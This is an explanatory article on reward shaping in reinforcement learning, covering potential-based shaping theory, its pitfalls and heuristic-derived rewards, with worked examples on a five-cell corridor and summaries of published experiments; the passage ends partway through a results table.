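# Reward shaping from heuristics and from guiding policies

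## What reward shaping is and why it is used

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. One reward, such as a point for winning a game or reaching the exit of a maze, defines the task. The designer adds a second reward to give the program useful feedback well before it wins or gets out. Animal training inspired the method, according to Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, and roboticists were using it by the early 1990s. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) mentions early cases that include a small mobile robot that took suggestions from a trainer and a program that learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal.

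The added reward can come from a rule of thumb or from an existing, usually imperfect program for the same task. Either source can greatly shorten training, but it can also teach the learner something the designer did not want.

### States, actions, returns and values

At each time step, the learner observes the state of its environment, s, and picks an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and returns a reward, r, which is a single number and often zero. Most of the theory assumes that the task is a Markov decision process, meaning that the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Many tasks come in episodes, which end when the learner enters a terminal state, such as the exit of the maze.

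A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the learner's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. To compare policies one needs a score for a whole stretch of behaviour, and the usual score is the return, the sum of all rewards from time t onwards with later rewards scaled down:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. According to Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, setting γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in a task that never ends, and favours policies that reach their goal sooner. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step, so γ = 0.9 amounts to looking about ten steps ahead.

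Returns vary from one episode to the next when the environment or the policy involves chance, so the theory works with averages. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s for a learner that follows π. Its companion Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

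which states how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. It can be negative, and averaged over the policy's own choices it comes to zero. The best policy is the one with the highest value in every state (there may be several, all with the same values), and its value function, V∗, satisfies a recursive equation named after Richard Bellman:

V∗(s) = max over a of the expected value of [ r + γ V∗(s′) ].

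The best return from a state comes from choosing the action that maximizes the next reward plus the discounted best return from the state that action leads to.

### A corridor of five cells

In a small example task, a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The learner can move left or right, but moving left from cell 0 leaves it there. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9.

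From cell 3, the best action gives the reward immediately, so the best return is 1. From cell 0, the learner needs four moves and receives the reward of 1 only on the fourth, so the best return is discounted over three steps to 0.9³ = 0.729. For comparison, the last column gives the value of a policy that picks left or right with equal probability.

| Cell | Fewest moves to cell 4 | Best return, V∗ | Value of the coin-toss policy |
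|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.729 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.336 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.712 |

A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives shorter routes to cell 4 a higher return. If γ were 1, every cell would have a best return of 1, because the learner can always reach cell 4 eventually, and a direct route would earn the same return as a long, wandering one. If γ were 0, only the last move would have any value. Murphy makes the same observation with a nearly identical grid.

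In the table, moving right in cell 3 has an advantage of 0.288 over the coin-toss policy's average choice. In cell 0 the same move has an advantage of only about 0.027, because a learner that goes on tossing coins will probably waste the progress. Far from the goal, good and bad actions have almost the same value, so a learner that estimates these values from noisy experience needs many samples to tell them apart.

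### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

The corridor's reward is sparse: it is zero on almost every step. Consider what a standard algorithm, Q-learning, does with it. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each move it adjusts one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and η is a step size. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate of the move's value (the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state) and the old estimate. If all estimates start at zero, this term is zero until the learner first enters cell 4, because every reward and estimate used to compute it is zero. Until then, no estimate changes, however many moves the learner makes.

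Before its first success, the learner can do little better than move at random. A walker that starts in cell 0 and picks each move by coin toss has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, of reaching the goal in four moves. It reaches the goal within eight moves a quarter of the time, and takes 20 moves on average. If the designer cut episodes off after eight moves, three episodes in four would give the learner no information about the reward.

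A computer can easily make twenty moves, but the figures get worse as the corridor grows. With 20 moves between start and goal, a straight run has a probability of about one in a million, and the average time to finish rises to 420 moves. That is still manageable, because the walker keeps some of its progress after a wrong move. If any wrong move sent it back to the start, the average would be about 2.1 million moves. Many practical tasks are partly like this. A robot that drops an object has to pick it up again, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

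After reaching the goal once, the learner still has to work out which of its actions deserved the reward. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. In the corridor, with η = 1, the first success sets the estimate for moving right from cell 3 to 1 and changes no other estimate. A second run straight to the goal sets the estimate for cell 2 to 0.9, a third sets cell 1 to 0.81, and only the fourth updates cell 0, to 0.729. A learner that wanders back and forth can carry the value further in one episode. Algorithms that update many earlier states from one reward reduce the delay. The extreme version waits for the end of the episode and credits every action with the full return that followed, but its estimates are much noisier because the return depends on everything else that happened on the way.

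*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between delayed and sparse rewards, which writers often conflate. When rewards are delayed, actions may affect outcomes all the time, but the effect appears late and the learner has to ignore the irrelevant decisions in between. When rewards are sparse, the outcome is almost the same whatever the learner does, except in a few rare situations. The survey borrows a measure of sparsity from earlier work: how much knowing the action changes the predicted distribution of returns, on average, under the policy that maximizes this change. A low value means that the learner learns little even from the most informative behaviour. The corridor's reward is both sparse and mildly delayed.

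Pignatelli and colleagues also separate finding a success from learning from it. In their example, the learner must pick up a key and later use it to open a door to reach a reward. Random behaviour will occasionally open the door, which is exploration, but working out that the key mattered is credit assignment. In experiments it is often hard to tell which of the two has failed, though their survey cites several studies in which common deep reinforcement learning algorithms had successes in their data and still could not extract a reliable signal from them. They considered it an open question how small a share of successes a method can learn from.

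### Adding a reward

Shaping attacks both difficulties by paying the learner along the way. The learner trains on the shaped reward

r′ = r + F,

where r is the task reward and F is the added reward. F may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Since returns are sums, the shaped return is the task return plus the discounted sum of all the F's collected on the way, and whether shaping helps or harms depends on what that second sum does to the ranking of actions.

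Suppose F gives a reward of 0.1 for every move to the right in the corridor. With η = 1, a single step right from cell 0 raises the estimate for that action to 0.1, while the estimate for moving left stays at zero. This gives the learner a basis for preferring right before it has ever reached the goal. Going straight to cell 4 is still the best policy under this shaped reward, but if the bonus were large enough, stepping back and forth forever would yield more reward.

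The bonus shortens what Laud and DeJong call the "reward horizon", which is roughly the number of steps the learner has to look ahead before the rewards it sees are enough to identify the best next action. In the corridor, the horizon falls from four to one, because without the bonus any look ahead of fewer than four steps from cell 0 shows only zeros. Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm built around this idea needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. This is a good reason to think that shortening the horizon helps a lot, although the proof covers only their own algorithm, which few people use.

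So they also ran ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode and a shaping function that had worked well in their earlier research. They varied how often the learner received the added reward. When it came after every action, the walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes. When the learner instead received the average of the last five values after every fifth action, this took 2,700 episodes. With the average given after every fifteenth action it took 4,500, and without shaping it took 7,000. Each figure comes from an average of ten runs. The ordering fits the theory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay. Because the learner received the average of the withheld values and not their sum, longer intervals also meant less added reward in total. The experiment also does not show how a poor shaping function would affect learning,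 since this one was already known to work well.

### Two separate questions

Whether F speeds up learning depends on F itself and on the learner's algorithm, how it explores and how long it trains. Usually the only way to find out is to train several times with F and several times without it, then compare the results.

Whether F changes which policy is best depends only on the environment, the two rewards and γ, not on the learner. For some kinds of F, one can prove the answer before any training. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the best-known result of this type, a form of F that never changes the set of best policies.

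Some definitions of shaping don't distinguish added rewards in general from those that leave the best policy unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues describe shaping as a change to the reward that improves learning without altering the best policy. That is true of the form that Ng and colleagues identified, but not of added rewards in general. Murphy notes that the added reward F can affect the best policy, as when a football-playing program that earns a reward for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

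Whether an added reward F preserves the best policy tells us little about whether it speeds up learning. An F that leaves the best policy unchanged may still push the learner in the wrong direction for its first thousand episodes. An F that changes the best policy may quickly bring the learner to behaviour that is decent but not the best, which can be a good choice when training time is short. With more training, the unshaped learner may catch up and overtake it. Comparisons have to score every learner on the task reward alone, whatever reward it trained on, because a learner that collects more and more added reward can show a rising shaped return while it gets worse at the task.

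F can come from a heuristic or from a guiding policy. A heuristic is an approximate rule or estimate of how good a state or action is, available to the designer before training starts, such as the distance left to the exit of a maze. A guiding policy is an existing policy for the task, often an imperfect one. F can reward the learner for choosing actions that the guiding policy would be likely to choose. It can also use the guiding policy's value estimates to reward the learner for reaching states or taking actions with a high estimated return under that policy.

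## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Whether a bonus for stepping right in the corridor changes the best policy depends on its size, b. From cell 3, the learner can finish, which earns 1 + b. It can also step back to cell 2, return to cell 3 and repeat this forever. Every second move then earns b, so the loop is worth

γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb / (1 − γ²) = 0.9b / 0.19 ≈ 4.74b.

Looping is worth more than finishing when 4.74b exceeds 1 + b, which happens when b is above about 0.27. With the earlier bonus of 0.1, finishing is worth 1.1 and looping 0.47. With b = 0.3, finishing is worth 1.3 and looping 1.42, so the best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the exit. The limit depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, distant bonuses are discounted less, and a bonus of 0.021 per step is already too large.

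Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a program that learned to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Ng and colleagues attributed such failures to added rewards that lack a particular form.

An obvious fix is to penalize the learner for a step away from the goal by as much as it is rewarded for a step towards it. Without discounting, the added rewards around any loop would then sum to zero. With discounting, the penalty must also account for when each reward or penalty arrives, as it does in the form proposed by Ng and colleagues.

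### Potential-based shaping

The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and sets

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that the task reward and the shaped reward then have the same best policies, whatever the potentials are and however the environment behaves. The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the F's is

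[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the added reward at each step is γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), its discounted sum over T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run never ends, the potentials are bounded, and γ is below 1, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner does not choose its starting state, so every policy collects the same added return.

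The proof that Ng and colleagues gave works through the Bellman equation. In terms of actions, the equation for the task is Q∗(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)], where E stands for the expected value. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The shaped reward is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) solves the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Because that equation has only one solution, these are the optimal action values in the shaped task. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal by the same margin. Advantages do not change either, because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q^π and V^π.

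For the corridor, let Φ be −0.3 times the number of steps to the goal.

| Cell | Φ | F for a step right | F for a step left | Best shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 1.929 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.36 | −0.18 | 1.71 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.33 | −0.21 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 1.3 |

From cell 3, finishing is worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. One lap back to cell 2 and forward again earns −0.24 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.057, and repeating the lap forever earns 0.057 / 0.19 = 0.3. Finishing is better by 1, which is the task reward that the looping learner gives up.

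The lap earns a positive added reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that loops earn nothing under potential-based shaping. Looping earns no more added reward in total than anything else the learner could do from the same state. Even a learner that pushes against the wall in cell 0 forever collects 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2, the same added return as on a straight run to the exit.

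If Φ equaled V∗, the best shaped return would be zero in every state, and the learner would need to look only one step ahead to recognize a good action. Ng and colleagues therefore suggest choosing potentials that approximate V∗. The approximation can come from a heuristic or from a guiding policy's value estimates.

### In what sense no other form will do

The theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces in full. If no Φ exists for which F equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no best policy under the shaped reward is a best policy for the task. This is a worst-case result, so a bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular environment, as a bonus of 0.1 per step to the right is in the corridor. A designer who knows the environment well enough can verify that such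 a bonus is safe, but without that knowledge, only the potential-based form is guaranteed to be safe.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that if F has the same discounted sum along all endless routes from any given state, it must be the discounted difference of some bounded potential. So if F is not potential-based, some state has two endless routes with different discounted sums of added reward. An environment could let the learner choose between these routes, with a task reward that slightly favours the one with the smaller sum. Training on the shaped reward would then select the other route, so adding F would change the best policy.

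The original converse applies when the designer knows nothing about which moves are possible. Usually the designer knows something, for example that the task takes place on a grid without jumps between distant cells, even if they don't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is still the only safe form in many such cases. Their result requires that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

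### Endings, cut-offs and mismatched discounts

Episodes in the corridor end, so the sum keeps its last term, γ^T Φ(s_T). In the table above, this term was zero because the exit had a potential of zero. Subtracting 1.2 from every potential, including that of the exit, leaves the differences between cells unchanged but makes looping the best policy again. From cell 3, looping forever now earns 1.5, while finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × (−1.2) + 1.5 = 1.42.

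The usual remedy is to give every terminal state a potential of zero, whether the episode ends in success or failure. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ. A potential based on distance is zero at the goal, but an episode may also end when a robot falls off a ledge a metre from the goal, and the designer then has to set the potential to zero by hand. Learning the potential from data does not guarantee that it is zero at terminal states, so the designer has to impose the condition there too. When γ = 1, Ng and colleagues also require that every policy is certain to reach a terminal state.

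Adding a constant to every reward can cause the same trouble in a task that can end. In the corridor, adding 0.2 makes wandering forever worth 2 and finishing from cell 3 worth only 1.2. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant c is potential-based shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, so it cannot change the best policy in a task that never ends.

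Experimenters also often end episodes after a fixed number of moves. Suppose they stop the corridor task after eight moves and keep the potentials in the table. A learner in cell 3 has then collected 0.39 more added return than one in cell 0 with the same starting point, though neither has reached the exit. Müller and Kudenko therefore require a potential of zero at the cut-off too. This removes the difference in added return, but a learner still pushing against the wall in cell 0 receives 1.2 on its last move because time has run out. If it cannot observe the clock, it will credit that reward to pushing against the wall. The alternative is to treat the cut-off as an interruption. The learner then updates its last estimate from the estimated value of the next state, as it would after any other move, and receives no extra reward for running out of time.

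The discount factor in F also has to be the one the learner uses for its returns. A designer may be tempted to leave it out and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If F contains some other factor g in place of γ, the sum over an endless run becomes

−Φ(s₀) + (g − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …],

and the part in brackets depends on the states that the learner visits. With g = 1 and γ = 0.9, the learner receives an extra reward of 0.1Φ for each state it enters. Negative potentials then hurry it along, and positive ones pay it to stay. Take a potential of 0.3 in cell 0 that rises by 0.3 per cell to 1.2 in cell 3, and is zero at the exit. With the plain difference, finishing from cell 3 is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Looping between cells 3 and 2 is worth −0.3 + 0.27 − 0.243 + …, or about −0.16, so looping wins. With the right factor, looping would be worth −1.2, and finishing would win by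 1 as before.

### Equivalence with initial values

Potential-based shaping adds the same return to every policy, so it is not obvious why it should speed up learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives an explanation for Q-learning by comparing two learners that go through the same sequence of moves. One receives potential-based rewards in addition to the task reward and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Every move changes both sets of estimates by the same amount.

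To see this, write the second learner's estimates as Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The term in brackets in its update is then

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for all actions, it can move out of the maximum, and the expression becomes r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the update of the learner with the added reward. Both learners' estimates therefore change by the same amount, so they remain Φ(s) apart, as they were at the start. In the corridor, with a step size of 1 and the potentials in the table, a first step right from cell 0 moves the shaped learner's estimate from 0 to 0.39 and the other learner's from −1.2 to −0.81.

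Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. A greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, and an ε-greedy learner does the same but occasionally moves at random. Adding the same constant to every estimate in a state does not affect these choices, so Wiewiora's two learners behave identically. He concluded that a designer who can list all states should set the initial estimates to Φ and leave the reward alone. The result extends to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates from the next action the learner takes. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for neural networks, or for learners whose choices depend on the absolute level of the estimates.

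In these settings, any speed-up comes from a better first guess. The guess directs the learner's early moves and gives it a basis for preferring some states to others before its first success. Experience gradually replaces the guess. A bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, a learner whose estimates start below the true values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. In a deterministic environment, starting the estimates above the true values reduces this to polynomial time.

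The potential in the table is a bad guess in this sense. Using it is equivalent to starting the value estimates at −1.2 in cell 0, where the best return is 0.729. If a greedy learner first moves left, into the wall, it earns a shaped reward of 0.12. Its estimate for moving left is then above the zero estimate for the untried move right, so it keeps moving into the wall unless random exploration makes it try moving right. The best policy under the shaped reward is still to walk straight to the exit.

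### Potentials over actions and over time

A potential over states can express that one state is better than another, but advice about actions needs a potential Φ(s, a). In 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to these potentials with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the amount subtracted from the action values now differs between actions. The learner therefore has to add the potential back when choosing an action, by taking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

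Omitting this step can make the learner choose the worse action even when the advice is good. In cell 3 of the corridor, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.81. If the designer recommends moving right by giving it a potential of 0.5 and gives moving left a potential of zero, the shaped values are 0.5 for right and 0.81 for left. A learner that compares these values directly will move left.

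Potentials may also change during training, for instance because the learner's knowledge of the environment improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that earlier proofs had assumed fixed potentials, and they extended the guarantee to

F = γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s),

where t is the time at which the learner leaves s and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. The sum still cancels, because the potential on arrival is the same number as the potential on the next departure. A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a choice of initial estimates, however.

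The cancellation can easily fail in modern deep reinforcement learning, where programs store past moves and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma explains that if the program recomputes the potential on arrival with a newer Φ but keeps the recorded potential on departure, the terms don't cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both with the current Φ restores the fixed-potential form until Φ changes again. But each change to Φ also changes the values the learner is trying to estimate, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner handles those changes.

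### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to reward particular moves than to put a number on every state. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), a method for converting any such advice into a potential. The learner trains a second value function alongside its ordinary estimates, using the negative of the advice reward, −R_adv, as the reward, and uses that function as the potential Φ_t(s, a).

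Once this second function has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −R_adv + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging shows that the added reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the advice R_adv on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless claimed that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They thought the learner only had to add back the initial potential Φ₀ when choosing actions. They had set Φ₀ to zero, so no correction seemed necessary.

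Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this was wrong. The sum of future added rewards starts from where the learner is now, so it equals −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the current potential. Correcting for the initial potential is therefore right only for the first move of training. The converse of the original theorem also gave reason to doubt the method, since it rules out a safe way to add arbitrary rewards and then choose actions without correcting for them. Advice that gives a reward of 0.3 for each step right in the corridor would lead a DPBA learner into the endless loop between cells 2 and 3.

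The 2015 experiments used only good advice, on a 20 × 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task, and DPBA learned faster than an unshaped learner in both. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced these results, then tried a 2 × 2 grid with an adviser that gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. In results averaged over 50 runs, the DPBA learner failed to find the best policy, and more exploration did not help, but a version that added back Φ_t found it.

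When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Good advice makes Φ negative, and increasingly so as training goes on. The learner therefore adds back a more negative number than the one that earlier shaped its estimates, which discourages the recommended moves. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed PIES, which leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice of actions by an amount that falls to zero.

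Researchers have also looked for ways to add rewards that were not designed as potentials, especially bonuses for exploring new states, without changing the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts such bonuses into potentials for episodic tasks. Generalized Reward Matching, from the same year, subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode, as Bahrpeyma describes it. The subtracted amount is scaled up to offset discounting, so the added return is zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) does not require the bonuses to cancel in this way, and instead corrects each one using the learner's own value estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, where the earlier corrections did no better than training without bonuses. The method's guarantee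 assumes that the training algorithm executes only stable policies once it has converged.

### Invariance and learning speed

Müller and Kudenko asked how to choose a potential that preserves the best policy and also speeds up learning. They looked at the first update in a state, when all estimates still have the same initial value Q₀. The update raises the estimate for a move only if the move's shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. A useful potential should therefore make the shaped reward higher than this threshold for moves to a higher potential and lower for all other moves.

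In the corridor with Q₀ = 0, the threshold is zero, and the potentials in the table fail because pushing against the wall has a shaped reward of 0.12. Potentials of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in cells 0 to 3, with zero at the exit, pass because every step right then has a positive shaped reward and every step left or into the wall has a negative one. The differences between potentials cannot be much larger. With potentials of 0.3 to 1.2, the step into the exit has a shaped reward of −0.2, so the learner's first success lowers its value estimate for that step.

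Shaping can also penalize small improvements. With a positive potential, F is negative whenever the potential rises by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.9, this penalizes any improvement smaller than 0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids the problem entirely, though one that grows exponentially reduces it, and they use one in their main experiments.

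Shaping can fail even with a perfect potential, Φ = V∗. One experiment used this potential on a 25 × 25 grid where only reaching the goal earned a reward. The best moves then had a shaped reward of exactly zero, and all other moves had a negative one. Learners that started with all estimates at 1 or at −1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. Learners that started at zero converged quickly, but their performance was unstable for a long period. Starting 0.01 away from zero avoided this instability.

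A neural network's initial estimates are hard to control, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises each reward by b, except on moves that end the episode. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r compensates for the initial estimates Q₀ and a constant task reward r.

They tested the shift with Q-learning on a grid, using a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. They set γ = 0.95, limited episodes to 250 steps and ran each setting five times. In one version of the task, the learner earned a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. For initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, the formula gives shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Learners whose shift matched their initial estimate found the best policy within 250,000 steps, and the others did not.

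The results were less consistent when the task gave a reward of −1 for every step. Again, only the matching shift led to the best policy in time, but some runs with that shift converged very quickly and others not at all. The shift is now about 1 per step, which lowers the potentials by about 20. Since terminal potentials stay at zero, the learner receives an added reward of about 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. In the unsuccessful runs, the learner kept returning to places where an earlier episode had been cut off.

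Müller and Kudenko also trained a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the learner receives a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. With a shift of zero or less, it learned faster and ended with a better policy than without shaping. With a positive shift, its performance stayed close to zero, probably because of the extra reward at the end of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so the learner would receive an extra 100 as soon as it let the pole fall.

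In Mountain Car, the learner must rock an underpowered car back and forth to get it out of a valley, and it loses 1 per step until it succeeds. The potential was the car's speed. Only shifts of 0 and 1 produced policies that solved the task reliably, and 1 worked best. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the shift cancelling the penalty per step. But the same shift adds 100 to the reward for reaching the top, and their experiment does not separate the two effects.

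The tasks are small, and the grid experiments used an unrealistically good potential. Still, outcomes ranged from quick success to complete failure even though, in theory, none of the shifts changed the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes obtaining potentials from a language model, but its pilot experiment ran without shaping and so did not test whether its potential speeds up learning.

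*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards that can change the best policy.

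## Rewards built from heuristics

To turn a heuristic into a reward, a designer picks an estimate, scales it to the task reward and decides how to award it. In the corridor, the obvious estimate is d, the number of steps left to the exit. A simple scheme adds a bonus for closeness, say 0.1 × (4 − d), each time the learner enters a cell. From cell 3, finishing earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, while shuttling forever between cells 2 and 3 earns (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3) / 0.19, or about 2.47, so the learner gets more reward by staying in the corridor.

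A penalty of 0.1 × d for each cell entered instead makes finishing better than shuttling: from cell 3, finishing is worth 1 and shuttling is worth about −1.53. Both schemes rank the cells in the same order and differ only by a constant 0.4 per move, but in a task that can end, that constant determines whether the learner leaves. Adding a potential difference to the reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ zero at the exit, avoids the problem because it preserves the best policy whatever heuristic estimate is used for Φ.

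The scale of a potential still matters because the potential acts as a first guess at the values. Distances count steps, while values are discounted returns. In the corridor, the best return from a cell d steps from the exit is 0.9^(d−1), so the natural way to convert a distance of d into a potential is to use 0.9^(d−1).

### Distance to the goal, and walls in the way

*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) used a distance heuristic for a simulated arm that has to bring its tip to a target. The task reward was −1 per step until the tip came within 0.01 of the target, and the heuristic was the task reward minus 100 times the remaining distance. Nothing stands between the arm and the target, so getting closer is always progress.

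Suppose a learner stands on a grid two cells to the left of its goal. A wall fills the cell between them and the cells directly above and below that one. The shortest route takes six moves: two up, two right and two down. If the designer counts cells as though the wall were not there, the learner's distance to the goal along this route is 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The learner has to move away from the goal twice before it gets any closer.

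Let the potential be 0.9^(d−1), with zero at the goal. Pushing against the wall gives an added reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, while the first step of the detour gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Pushing is better over a single step, but pushing forever adds up to −0.9, while the detour is worth −0.31 including the task reward. The detour is still the best policy, but the potential makes early learning favour the wall. A learner that mostly repeats what has worked so far may take a long time to get round it.

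The designer could instead measure distance along the shortest open path. This distance falls by one with every step of the detour, but computing it requires a map, and a designer who can compute it from every cell has already solved the task.

### Estimates from a simplified task

A compromise from classical planning is to solve an easier version of the task and use the cost of that solution as the estimate. A planning problem describes each state as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes all the goal facts true. A standard simplification ignores the effects that make facts false, so a robot that has driven from A to B counts as being in both places.

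Two common heuristics, h_add and h_FF, use this simplification. Suppose a robot outside a closed room has to switch on a lamp and pick up a book inside, and the only other action it needs is to open the door first. The heuristic h_add estimates the number of actions for each goal fact separately and adds the estimates, which gives 2 for the lamp and 2 for the book, or 4 in total. The heuristic h_FF combines the actions into one plan, so it counts opening the door only once and gives 3.

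Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, turned both heuristics into potentials. Their task reward was −1 per step until the goal. With the goal h steps away, the discounted return is

−(1 − γ^h) / (1 − γ),

and they used this as the potential instead of −h. At γ = 0.9, four steps are worth −3.44 and not −4. The conversion also keeps the potential finite when the heuristic is infinite, as it can be at a dead end. In their experiments γ was 0.999999, however, at which the conversion changes an estimate of 40 steps by less than 0.001.

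The learner was a neural network that output a correction to the potential, and its value estimate for a state was the potential plus this correction. Gehring and colleagues trained it on small problems from eight planning domains, with 20 runs of 50,000 steps per setting. They used the trained estimates to guide a greedy search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far. A test problem counted as solved if the search reached the goal within 100,000 state evaluations. The test problems were much larger than the training problems. In the blocks domain, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order, the training problems had 2 to 6 blocks and the test problems had 10 to 50.

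Shaping greatly increased how often the learner reached a goal in training. In the ferry domain, where ferries move cars between ports, the learner reached a goal 516 times on average without shaping, 976 times with h_add and 949 times with h_FF. In logistics, where trucks and aircraft deliver packages, the averages were 93, 502 and 488. Shaping lowered the average only with h_add in visitall, a domain about visiting cells on a grid, where it fell from 211 to 198.

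The table gives the average number of test problems solved. "Alone" means that the search used the heuristic without any learning.

| Domain (test problems) | Trained without shaping | h_add alone | Trained with h_add | h_FF alone | Trained with h_FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (250) | 73 | 126 | 187 | 87 | 104 |
| Ferry (250) | 40 | 138 | 234 | 250 | 250 |
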